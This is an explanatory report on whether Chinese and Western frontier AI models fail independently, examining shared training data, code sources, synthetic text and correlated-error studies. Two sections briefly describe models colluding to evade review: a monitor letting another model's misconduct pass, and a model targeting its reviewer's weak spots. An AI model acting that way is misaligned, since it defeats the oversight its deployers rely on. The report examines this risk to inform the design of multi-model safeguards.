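# How Independent Chinese Frontier AI Models Are from Western Ones

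## What independence between model lineages means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and companies in the United States and China make most of them. The Chinese companies compete with American and European ones, answer to a different government, and face US restrictions on the chips they can buy and rent. Their models therefore look like natural second opinions: a fault that every American model overlooks might be plain to one from Beijing or Hangzhou. It might also escape all of them, if they learned from the same text, copied the same designs or trained on one another's answers. How independent the Chinese models are depends on which of those things they share. It also depends on whether the things they don't share change how the models err, judge and misbehave, or only which political questions they refuse. ("Western" covers the US and Europe,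 but most of the evidence concerns US models.)

### The Chinese developers and the making of a model

Alibaba makes Qwen, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Zhipu (or Z.AI) makes GLM, and DeepSeek and MiniMax release models under their own names. As of early December 2026, the newest models include DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent's Hy4, which OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* compares, and Qwen4-Max, which OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* covers. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash appear in CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). MiniMax launched H3, which generates video with sound, in July (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*).

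Several of these companies give away the weights of some of their models, the billions or trillions of numbers (parameters) adjusted during training. Anyone can then run, alter or build on the model. Such models are usually called "open source", though People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the term mostly means open weights. Companies usually keep the training data and methods secret, as CafeF points out. Outsiders can therefore test an open Chinese model's behaviour in as much detail as they like, but they have to infer most of what went into it.

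Developers build a model in stages, and any stage can make it less independent of other models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained for conversation. In November, Baidu published one, Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, for developers to adapt to their own needs. If two companies pretrain on the same pages, their models pick up the same errors and gaps.

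Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks in many steps with software tools. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This stage alone can change a model's abilities a lot. Zhipu kept the same base model when it moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 and, by its own figures, improved coding capability by 50% (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*). At this stage, a developer depends on other companies mostly through the examples. It can collect answers from another company's stronger model and train on those, a method called distillation. US companies allege that several Chinese rivals distilled their models without permission, and Moonshot denies that distillation was behind the gains of Kimi K3.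 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation affect post-training and so the interim releases, while limits on rented computing power affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the model behind a website or an app, adds standing instructions, and often adds filters, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers and block some of them. These filters aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home doesn't get them, but does get any refusals that post-training has put into the model. A difference between two chatbots can therefore come from any of the stages, and you can't tell which from the transcript alone.

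### Ownership, inputs and behaviour

A lineage is a series of models that descend from one another through weights, data or training recipes, usually within one company. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 belong to one lineage in the strictest sense, since they share a base model. Two models are independent to the degree that knowing how one fails doesn't help you predict how the other fails. They can be largely independent for one kind of failure and barely independent for another. For example, they might make unrelated arithmetic mistakes but fall for the same trick question.

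Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same point about AI systems that write, defend and test software. He treats independence as a measurable property of a pair, so a reviewer can be independent of one programmer and heavily correlated with another. He lists what two systems can share, including training data, base weights, teacher models, safety training and the software tools around the model. Buying from a different vendor addresses a shared training procedure but only part of a shared lineage. He notes that training data typically overlap across vendors.

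That breakdown helps distinguish three claims that are often described with the same word, "independent". Separate ownership means different shareholders, managers and governments. Separate inputs means different data, teachers, weights, designs and rules. Separate behaviour means that the models fail on different things. Engineering practice has relied on ownership because anyone can check it. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between the developer and the checker. But as Ghanem observes, two organisations can meet all of those conditions and still build on the same base model, and they would then have the same blind spots.

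Models from separate companies are not necessarily independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that one from Google and one from the US company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link.

Whether two models behave independently also depends on which behaviour is measured. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how far apart each pair was in two ways. One measure compared the meaning of the answers. The other used a compression program to detect regularities in the order of the characters, after allowing for how often each character occurred. They then scored how often the same pairs gave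 identical wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions, on a scale where 0 is chance. Distance in meaning made almost no difference, with the closest pairs scoring 0.141 and the most distant 0.139. On the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. This association is modest, and nobody has yet shown that picking models by it makes a better team. Still, the results suggest that two models that give different opinions may have the same weaknesses. Tieman and Markou sensibly conclude that diversity should be defined in terms of the failure it is meant to protect against.

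A difference in behaviour between models can reflect a disposition or only surface compliance. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across topics, languages and settings. Surface compliance affects only the topics that a rule names, and leaves the model's knowledge and other behaviour unchanged. A Chinese chatbot would be showing only surface compliance if it declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square because the law required it to, but otherwise answered as an American one would. That difference is easy to notice, but it would not help the chatbot find a bug that the American model missed.

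A tendency to give the same stock answers is one candidate disposition. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Models also converged on stock answers across a hundred varied prompts. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower figure gives only a sense of scale, since answers to the same prompt naturally resemble each other more. The queries were in English and the models are now old, so the finding does not show a disposition in the full sense, but a habit like this is easy to miss because the models agree.

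### The case for diversity

People who hand important work to AI often don't want to rely on one model. They have one write the code and another review it, or they put the same question to several and take the majority answer. The worry is that many systems will fail at once for the same reason. A related worry is collusion, in which a model set to watch another lets its misconduct pass, or the two work together against the people who deployed them. Mixing models from rival lineages is the obvious remedy, and Kim and colleagues note that a large literature assumes, often without saying so, that it works. Spelled out, the argument goes:

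1. Rival lineages have different inputs.
2. Different inputs produce different failures.
3. Models can catch or outvote failures that they do not share.

The main objection to the claim about inputs is that rival developers may draw on the same web pages, teacher models and published designs. Even different inputs may not produce different failures, because some problems may be hard for every model, and models may converge on the same mistakes as they improve. A second model also does little to catch or outvote the first one's errors when the same hidden weakness, misleading document or attacker can affect both. We therefore need evidence on how much Chinese and Western developers have in common, whether their remaining differences lead their models to make different errors, and whether those errors differ in the cases where a safeguard depends on it.

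### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of cases, and harm follows only if both fail. If the failures are independent, that happens on 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. In general the joint rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the failure rate of each system and ρ is the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are independent, 1 if the two always fail together. The added term is the covariance, the part of the joint rate that the individual rates don't predict. With a correlation of 0.5 the sum is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, so both systems fail on 5.5% of cases. The second system is still worth having. But it stops 45% of the first one's failures, where an independent one would have stopped 90%.

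| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails on 10% of cases | Both fail, if each fails on 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.109% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.505% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two systems' failures does the most harm when those failures are rare. If each system fails on a tenth of cases, a correlation of only 0.1 roughly doubles the rate at which both fail, compared with independent systems. If each fails on a hundredth, the same correlation multiplies that rate by about eleven. The failures people most want a second lineage to guard against are presumably rare, so a correlation too small to cause concern on an exam could still remove most of the protection.

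Two systems' failures can also be correlated without any contact between the systems or inputs in common. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard and the rest are trivial, and each system fails at random on half of the hard ones, or 10% of all cases. Both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 5% of the total, so the correlation is about 0.44. The statisticians Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this mechanism for ordinary software in the 1980s, and Ghanem builds on their work. His proposed test divides the rate at which a reviewer misses a particular programmer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently of that programmer. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer misses 55% of the programmer's flaws and 10% of the others, so the ratio is 5.5.

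### What mixed systems have delivered so far

Software engineers had this argument long before language models. In N-version programming, proposed in 1977, separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions are run, and their outputs are put to a vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. They used 27 programs written by different people for the same missile-interception task, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

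*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. It used 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cursor and Alibaba's Qwen series, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases and went on to a million random ones. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A good part of the trouble came from a geometry error. The task requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs computed the circle that runs through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

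Switching to another agent system, which usually meant another company's model, helped somewhat. Among pairs in which both programs had at least one failure, 65% of those from the same system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different systems. Voting helped more. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Ron and colleagues rightly count this in favour of the method, but with individual failure rates this low, a majority of three independent programs would fail on average only about once in two million cases. Voting is very good at removing the errors of one unusually bad program, as the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, but it is poor at removing mistakes that many programs share.

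All of these results come from one specification, parts of which are ambiguous, and ambiguities cause errors in programs whatever their origin. But Campos (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Mixed-model teams of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the reliability gain that independence would give, while teams drawn from a single model achieved less than 30%.

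Neither experiment shows how independence changes as models improve, but other evidence suggests that it declines. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak ones from the same company. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even across companies. If this holds generally, the company that made a model is a poor guide to how it will fail and will become a poorer one as models improve, which weakens the case for buying from several vendors as insurance.

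Collusion also weakens the argument, because the formula above treats failures as accidents. A model trying to get something past its reviewer would look for cases where the reviewer is weak, so a low average correlation offers little reassurance. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) lists other ways around a mixed system, such as a common tool interface that compromises supposedly separate models together, or an attacker who gains access to more than one of them. The paper concludes that mixing lineages reduces risk, because more things have to go wrong before a harmful action gets past review, but doesn't prove that a system is trustworthy. That seems about right, though it leaves open how many more things would have to go wrong.

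### Why Chinese and Western models are the best available test

Few people would be surprised if the models of two San Francisco AI companies had most of their inputs in common, because the companies hire from the same pool of engineers, work mainly in the same language and live under the same laws. A defender of diversity could reply that the buyer should have looked further afield. But a buyer could hardly look further than US and Chinese companies, which have different owners, regulators and home markets. Their users write in different languages on different platforms, and both governments have reasons to push the companies apart. If even these lineages turn out to have much the same inputs, the premise that rivals have different ones is doubtful everywhere.

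The inference runs in one direction only. Evidence that DeepSeek and OpenAI fail independently would say nothing about OpenAI and Anthropic.

Separation in hardware is also less relevant to the independence of models than it looks. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen on its own chips, and VOA reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. These are large changes in supply, but chips mostly affect how big a model a company can train, and how soon. A model should learn much the same things from the same text on a Huawei processor as on one from Nvidia.

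A fair comparison must also separate origin from ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OhmyNews reports scores of 56.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 36.8 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without tools. With search and code execution, the scores are 63.6 and 63.9. Without tools, there must be many questions that only the DeepSeek model gets wrong. An analyst could mistake those errors for evidence of independence, when they show only that the model is less capable without tools. The informative cases are the questions both models get wrong, provided the models are similarly accurate or the analysis corrects for the difference.

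## Common Crawl and other sources both sides train on

Pretraining text is the largest input to a language model, and much of it is freely available. Common Crawl, a US non-profit, publishes a regularly updated archive of web pages, and most developers build part of their pretraining data from it. How much this leads American and Chinese models to make the same errors depends on which text each company takes from the web and how it processes that text.

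### What the Chinese developers disclose

The strongest evidence that Chinese developers use Common Crawl comes from models that are no longer among the best. In *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, Wang, Jo and Mimno (2026) reviewed what five Chinese developers had published about their data. The company 01.AI reported that Common Crawl made up 80% of the data for its Yi models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the web pages in InternLM's data came mainly from Common Crawl. Alibaba named the kinds of text it used but did not name any archive. DeepSeek had disclosed so little about V3, the base of its R1 reasoning model, that Wang and colleagues listed V3's sources as "unclear".

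Newer reports give larger numbers but name few additional sources. The table combines the findings of Wang and colleagues with Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The descriptions of sources for Yi, InternLM and Qwen come from reports on earlier versions.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | What the developer discloses about the text |
|---|---|---|
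| Yi-1.5 | 3.1 trillion | Common Crawl (80%), encyclopedias, books, papers, code |
| InternLM3 | 4 trillion | Web pages, mainly from Common Crawl; papers, patents, books |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | Public web documents, encyclopedias, books, code |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | Several languages beyond English and Chinese |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | Includes synthetic text based on high-quality sources |
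| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | Web pages, books, papers; code from Software Heritage and GitHub, among others |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | Web pages, mathematics, code, scientific papers, technical reports |

DeepSeek built V4's corpus on V3's, so most of V3's data is presumably still there. An undisclosed source can therefore remain in the training data of a developer's models for years. Moonshot likewise built K2.5 on K2, adding about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published the weights, some of the code and its data collection method, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that it withheld the datasets.

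The claim that DeepSeek's latest models learned from Common Crawl is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. Tens of trillions of tokens are hard to find anywhere else. A company can run its own crawler, but it will fetch many of the same public pages.

### From a crawl to a corpus

A raw crawl makes poor training text. Developers generally process it in five steps:

1. They extract the text. A saved page consists largely of menus, adverts and layout code, and a crude extraction program loses tables and formulas along with the clutter.
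2. They identify the language. A small classifier labels each page, and pages in unwanted languages drop out, as do some that the classifier gets wrong.
3. They remove duplicates. The same press release can appear on a thousand sites and in dozens of snapshots of the web. Exact copies are easy to find, while near-copies require "fuzzy" matching, which looks for long stretches of similar wording.
4. They filter for quality. Simple rules discard spam, and then a classifier scores the remaining pages by their resemblance to examples of good text. The developer decides how high a page must score.
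5. They mix the web text with code, papers, books and other material, and decide how many times the model will read each source.

The last step alone can produce very different corpora from the same sources. Suppose two developers have the same 9 trillion tokens of web text and 1 trillion of code. One uses everything once, so code makes up 10% of its training data. The other keeps only the best third of the web text and uses the code three times, so code makes up half. The second developer's model will probably be better at programming and recall fewer obscure facts.

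Developers rarely publish enough to reconstruct such a mixture, but *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) does. For every source, including those the team considered and left out, it lists the tokens available, the number of passes, the product of the two and the resulting share. Meta's breakdown for Llama 3, as *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises it, is by subject: of 15.6 trillion tokens, about 50% were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Those percentages don't show how many of Llama's pages also went into Qwen.

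### Shared filters and ready-made datasets

Processing can also make two corpora more alike than the crawls they came from. Suppose two developers each keep the best tenth of their crawl, and half the pages in each crawl are also in the other. If they used unrelated measures of quality, only 5% of the pages one developer kept would also be in the other's corpus. If they used the same classifier with the same cutoff, the figure would be 50%. The pages they didn't share would also resemble each other, because they would have been selected for the same qualities.

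To choose web pages for GLM-5, Zhipu added a classifier based on DCLM, a public project led by researchers in the US that compares ways of selecting training data. Zhipu's version uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Zhipu trained another classifier on Wikipedia entries and on examples that a language model had labelled, and used it to recover uncommon facts from pages of middling or low quality. Western developers who use DCLM, or who treat Wikipedia as the standard of useful knowledge, will tend to favour the same sorts of page.

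Zhipu doesn't give enough detail to show how strong this effect is. It built its own variant of the DCLM classifier, which may well select different text from the original. It also doesn't identify the language model that labelled the examples. If two companies used the same model for labelling, both of their filters would favour text that the model tends to label as valuable knowledge, even if the companies wrote the rest of their filters themselves.

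Some developers skip most of these choices by adopting a corpus that somebody else has already processed. Nvidia publishes Nemotron-CC, a set of cleaned and partly rewritten versions of Common Crawl. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that Nemotron data make up about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train its model, which has an emphasis on Korean. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, that were also trained on web text from Nemotron-CC, excluding every part graded below medium-high quality. Neither model is Chinese, but both show how heavily developers who need trillions of tokens can rely on data that an American chip company has already cleaned.

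### Code, papers and reference works

Developers' training data can differ less outside the general web. They can choose among billions of web pages, but there is only one Wikipedia, one arXiv (the main archive of preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science) and a handful of sites that host most public code. The Pile, an older English-centred dataset used to train the Pythia research models, combined web text and books with code and arXiv papers. DeepSeek now puts particular emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports.

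Zhipu's account of its code data is the most detailed. It took fresh copies of the major code-hosting sites, repaired faulty records in files from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and ended up with 28% more unique tokens than before. It also collected about 10 million pairs from GitHub, each an issue (a bug report or request) and the pull request (a proposed code change) that addressed it. After filtering, these pairs came to about 160 billion tokens. For reinforcement learning, Zhipu took programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and from public collections such as TACO. Much of K2-Horizon's code data also came from public collections, including RefineCode, Stack-Edu and Nvidia's datasets.

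The overlap between Chinese and Western corpora is therefore probably greatest in code and mathematics. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model from one lineage to review code from another. If thousands of public repositories handle time zones or passwords in the same faulty way, both models have trained on many examples of the fault and may treat it as normal practice. But training on a bug doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. The GitHub pairs contain repairs as well as faults. Reinforcement learning can also reward programs that pass tests, which discourages some faults, even ones that were common in pretraining, but does little about flaws the tests don't cover.

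### Rewriting the web with language models

Many developers now train on pages rewritten by a language model as well as the originals, so that the training data includes the same facts in different words. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2 to get more out of its limited supply of high-quality text. According to a reader's notes, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), it rewrote long knowledge texts chunk by chunk and rewrote mathematical material in the style of a student's study notes.

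Other developers use very large amounts of synthetic text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how a contractor, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the US company Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. About three quarters of the Nemotron-CC tokens that K2-Horizon's developers kept came from a model rephrasing web documents, translating them into English, or writing questions and answers based on them.

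Other developers try to keep machine-written text out, at least from some sources. Zhipu filters synthetic, AI-generated and template-based text out of its mathematical and scientific documents, although it uses synthetic material in later training. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text gradually lose the variety of human writing. Such filters may also remove some of the chatbot answers that people post online. Two companies that start from the same crawl can therefore end up with corpora that differ considerably in style and emphasis.

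Whether rewriting makes lineages more independent depends mainly on which model does it. If each company uses its own, their corpora should become less alike in wording, explanation and choice of detail. The facts will change less: a false date copied from a popular website will usually still be false in the paraphrase, and may now appear in five versions instead of one. If two companies use the same rewriting model, their corpora become more alike even when the original pages differ. Upstage, a Korean company, generated 4.5 trillion tokens for its model with its own Solar Pro 2 and other open models, according to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). SK Telecom, also Korean, used stronger open models alongside its own for A.X K2, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A few popular open models could become a common source like Common Crawl, but harder to trace.

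### Does shared text lead to shared behaviour?

Wang and colleagues have some evidence on this, but it concerns languages and is of little use for judging errors of fact. They compared six Chinese and four Western open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across 21 languages and language variants. They tested reading comprehension and how well each model predicts a text in a given language compared with the same text in English. The average Chinese and Western scores rose and fell together across the languages, with a correlation of 0.93. Chinese models did well in French and German, but their only clear advantage was in Mandarin. This suggests that Chinese-language sources, or greater weight on them, can make a model differ from Western ones.

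The correlation is weaker evidence of shared data than it looks. French is plentiful on the web and Lao is scarce, so any two developers who sample the web broadly will produce models that are better at French than at Lao, even if they never use the same page. In addition, one of the six Chinese models is a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Meta's Llama, so an American company did its pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest that shared training resources and pressure to do well on the same international, mostly English benchmarks could both explain the pattern, but they didn't test either explanation.

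Their result is evidence against the idea that a different government and home market are enough to produce a very different corpus. It doesn't show whether the models get the same facts wrong. Tieman and Markou found that closeness in meaning between open-ended answers hardly predicted shared errors, so one kind of similarity may not imply the other.

Better disclosure by both Chinese and American developers would make shared errors easier to explain. When a Chinese and an American model give the same wrong answer, the cause might be a page in both training sets, filters that favoured the same kind of source, one model's training on the other's output, or a question that misleads everyone. An outsider could rule some of these out by searching both training sets for the false claim, but not with only a token count and a list of text types. Even the unusually full accounting for the German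 and English model identifies datasets rather than individual pages, and its developers call some of the token counts approximate. Secrecy also prevents a company from proving that its data are different. A buyer who wants a second model with different pretraining can't choose one from the published descriptions and has to compare the models' errors directly.

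## Chinese-language data and domestic platforms

Chinese text is the input that seems most likely to distinguish Chinese models from Western ones. Chinese AI companies employ people who can judge its quality, and a few own the platforms where hundreds of millions of people write it. But this text makes their models more independent only if Western companies lack it and it changes more than how well a model handles Chinese.

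### How much Chinese the models read

Estimates of the Chinese share of the web depend heavily on what the estimators count. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) cites a 1.3% figure from the internet tracker W3Techs. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) puts the share at 19% of all web pages, but under 3% on the million most visited sites. For training data, the share in Common Crawl is more useful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, read the archive's language labels and found that 45.14% was English and 5.19% was Chinese, or about a terabyte of Chinese text in each monthly crawl.

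Much of that terabyte is junk. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Alibaba funded, trained a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) on a sample of one crawl a year. The tokenizer turns frequently repeated strings into single tokens, so the researchers could find stock phrases without a list of banned words. They kept the tokens with three or more Chinese characters and had a language model sort them, aided by web searches, into normal content and five kinds of "pollution": pornography, gambling, gaming, online video and odd fragments. In the February 2026 crawl, pollution made up 79.5% of the counted tokens, up from 38.0% a year earlier.

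These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the count leaves out words of one or two characters, which include most of the common Chinese words, and treats harmless phrases such as "watch online" as pollution. Still, anyone who wants a lot of good Chinese text has to throw away much of the crawl or look elsewhere.

Developers can also give Chinese more weight than it has in Common Crawl, which has almost nine English pages for every Chinese one. The models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) trained on four English tokens for every Chinese one. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) lists 743 billion English tokens, 555 billion Chinese tokens and 689 billion tokens of code. That mixture is unusually heavy in Chinese, but Chinese still made up 27% of the total, less than code.

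Both are research projects from 2024, and commercial developers have been vaguer. Wang and colleagues quote Alibaba as saying that "a significant portion" of Qwen2's data was in English and Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that English and Chinese web pages made up 86% of InternLM2's text. Neither statement includes a separate figure for Chinese.

### Corpora anyone can download

Several Chinese institutions publish cleaned Chinese text for training. The table lists the main corpora that Zhang and colleagues audited, with the share of long tokens they classed as pollution. BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

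| Corpus | Publisher and year | Size | Origin and filtering | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao 2.0 Base | BAAI, 2021 | 200 GB, from a 3 TB collection | Web pages dense in text; rule-based cleaning | 0.50% |
| WanJuan 1.0 (text) | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2023 | Over 1 TB | Web pages, books, patents, textbooks, exams; duplicate and safety filters | 0.75% |
| SkyPile | Skywork, 2023 | 620 GB, about 150 billion tokens | 233 million web pages; filters for quality and sensitive data | 0.61% |
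| ChineseWebText | CASIA-LM, 2023 | 1.42 TB | Common Crawl; a model scores each text for quality | 2.35% |
| MAP-CC | M-A-P, 2024 | About 800 billion tokens | Common Crawl, encyclopedias, papers, books | 0.69% (Common Crawl part) |
| CCI3-HQ | BAAI, 2024 | About 500 GB | "Trusted" Chinese sites; two-stage filter | 0.55% |

Chinese curation makes a difference. OSCAR, a multilingual collection that European institutions derived from Common Crawl with much lighter filtering, scored 83.4%, and Google's mC4 scored 25.4%. The curated corpora MAP-CC and SkyPile each contain more than half of the other's polluted tokens, so their filters seem to miss similar material.

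But companies outside China can use all of this text too. An American developer can download WanJuan as easily as Alibaba can. The largest open collection in the audit, HPLT 3.0, is European and has nearly 3 trillion tokens of simplified Chinese, more than three times as many as MAP-CC. The public Chinese corpora are also small by current standards. MAP-CC is less than 3% the size of GLM-5's training data.

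American models have also picked up unsavory text from the Chinese web. Zhang and colleagues write that when OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers found spam, pornography and gambling phrases among the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. In January 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported seeing Chinese gambling phrases in the middle of programming work.

### Closed platforms and state data

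The text that might distinguish Chinese models from Western ones is inside apps. Tencent's WeChat carries articles as well as messages, and ByteDance's Douyin is the Chinese version of TikTok. According to The Next Web, neither shares its data with outside developers. Open web crawls also contain little from Baidu, which hosts the nearest Chinese equivalents of Wikipedia and Yahoo Answers. Based on figures in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Baidu supplies about 0.1% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned collection that merges OSCAR and mC4. Chinese Wikipedia supplies about 0.04%.

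Tencent may well train its Hy models on WeChat articles, and ByteDance its own models on Douyin captions, but owning the platforms doesn't prove it. A company may have legal or commercial reasons to keep users' writing out of a model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu don't own comparable platforms, and WeChat is closed to them in much the same way as it is to OpenAI. If platform data does produce a distinct lineage, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are the companies to examine, but most comparisons of Chinese and Western models use DeepSeek or Qwen.

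The Chinese government is trying to increase the supply of training data. In June 2026, the National Data Administration announced a plan for validated training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and farming. The plan is too recent to have shaped the models now in use. Earlier efforts had limited results. Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* reports that administrative and public data remained largely closed to AI training, even after the release of some datasets. Publishers are also resisting. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning in a new translation forbidding the use of the text for AI training. If the plan succeeds, Chinese models may give better answers about Chinese factories and hospitals, which would help a buyer who needs a second opinion on those subjects.

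### Do Chinese models speak China's languages?

Wang and colleagues began with four priorities a Chinese developer might have: competing on international benchmarks like other developers, investing in Mandarin, supporting China's other languages as well as Mandarin, or favouring the larger languages of East and Southeast Asia. Each would produce a different pattern in the models' abilities. The study found that Chinese and Western models have much the same strengths across languages.

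The first test used 997 sentences that professional translators had put into many languages. For each language, Wang and colleagues calculated Information Parity:

IP = NLL(English) / NLL(other language)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how badly a model predicts a text, summed over its tokens. Parity is a sentence's NLL in English divided by the NLL of its translation, so a sentence with an NLL of 60 in English and 80 in French has a parity of 0.75. Higher parity means the model handles the language better relative to English. The 0.93 correlation between the Chinese and Western averages comes from this test. In simplified Mandarin, every Chinese model had higher parity than every Western one, and the Chinese models also did better in Cantonese.

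On the second test, which had 900 multiple-choice reading questions in each of 17 languages, the correlation was 0.99. The base models were less alike. Before post-training, the Chinese models read better than the Western ones in almost every language that either group could read well. After it, they had a clear advantage only in Mandarin, because the Western models, especially Meta's Llama 3, had gained more. Some of that gain may just be practice at answering questions in the required format. Even so, a difference between base models can mostly disappear from the finished products.

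For the third test, Wang and colleagues showed each model 101 texts in each of four minority languages of China and asked it to name the language. Most models recognised at least three quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts. Most couldn't identify Uyghur, and all did badly on Kazakh in the Arabic script used in China. Llama 3, an American model, did best on Uyghur, and the Chinese model Baichuan2 did worst in all four languages.

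This pattern fits a developer that puts Mandarin first and otherwise competes on international benchmarks. DeepSeek, for example, tested R1 on ten English benchmarks and three Chinese ones. Evidently, a country's companies can build models that don't learn a language spoken there. However, the study covers only small models that are several generations old, so the result needs to be replicated on current flagship models.

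### Facts in other languages

In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check with a slightly newer Chinese series, Qwen3. They took 500 facts from the public database Wikidata, made four false versions of each by swapping in a wrong subject or object, and asked five models whether each statement was true. They tested eight languages, including Korean and Japanese but not Chinese.

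In Korean, the American and Chinese models of similar size made nearly opposite errors. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements but rejected 25% of the false ones with a randomly chosen subject, while Qwen3-8B accepted 40% of the true statements and rejected 89% of those false ones. The gap was much smaller in English, so a comparison in English alone would have missed most of it. There, Llama accepted 80% of the true statements and rejected 70% of the false ones, while Qwen3 accepted 61% and rejected 83%.

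Qwen's Chinese origin may not explain this result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also American, accepted 67% of the true Korean statements and rejected 78% of the same false ones, although it had the advantage of having written the sentences. Much of the contrast between Llama and Qwen3 may also come from how readily each labels statements true. Their errors would then differ even if neither model had knowledge that the other lacked.

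### Does more Chinese text change a model's judgment?

A Chinese model can contain more information about China than an American one and still make the same moral judgements. It might recognise a provincial tax form that was not in Llama's training data, yet give the same advice as Llama about whether to lie to a friend. To distinguish differences in moral judgement from differences in knowledge, researchers have to ask Chinese and American models the same moral questions in both Chinese and English.

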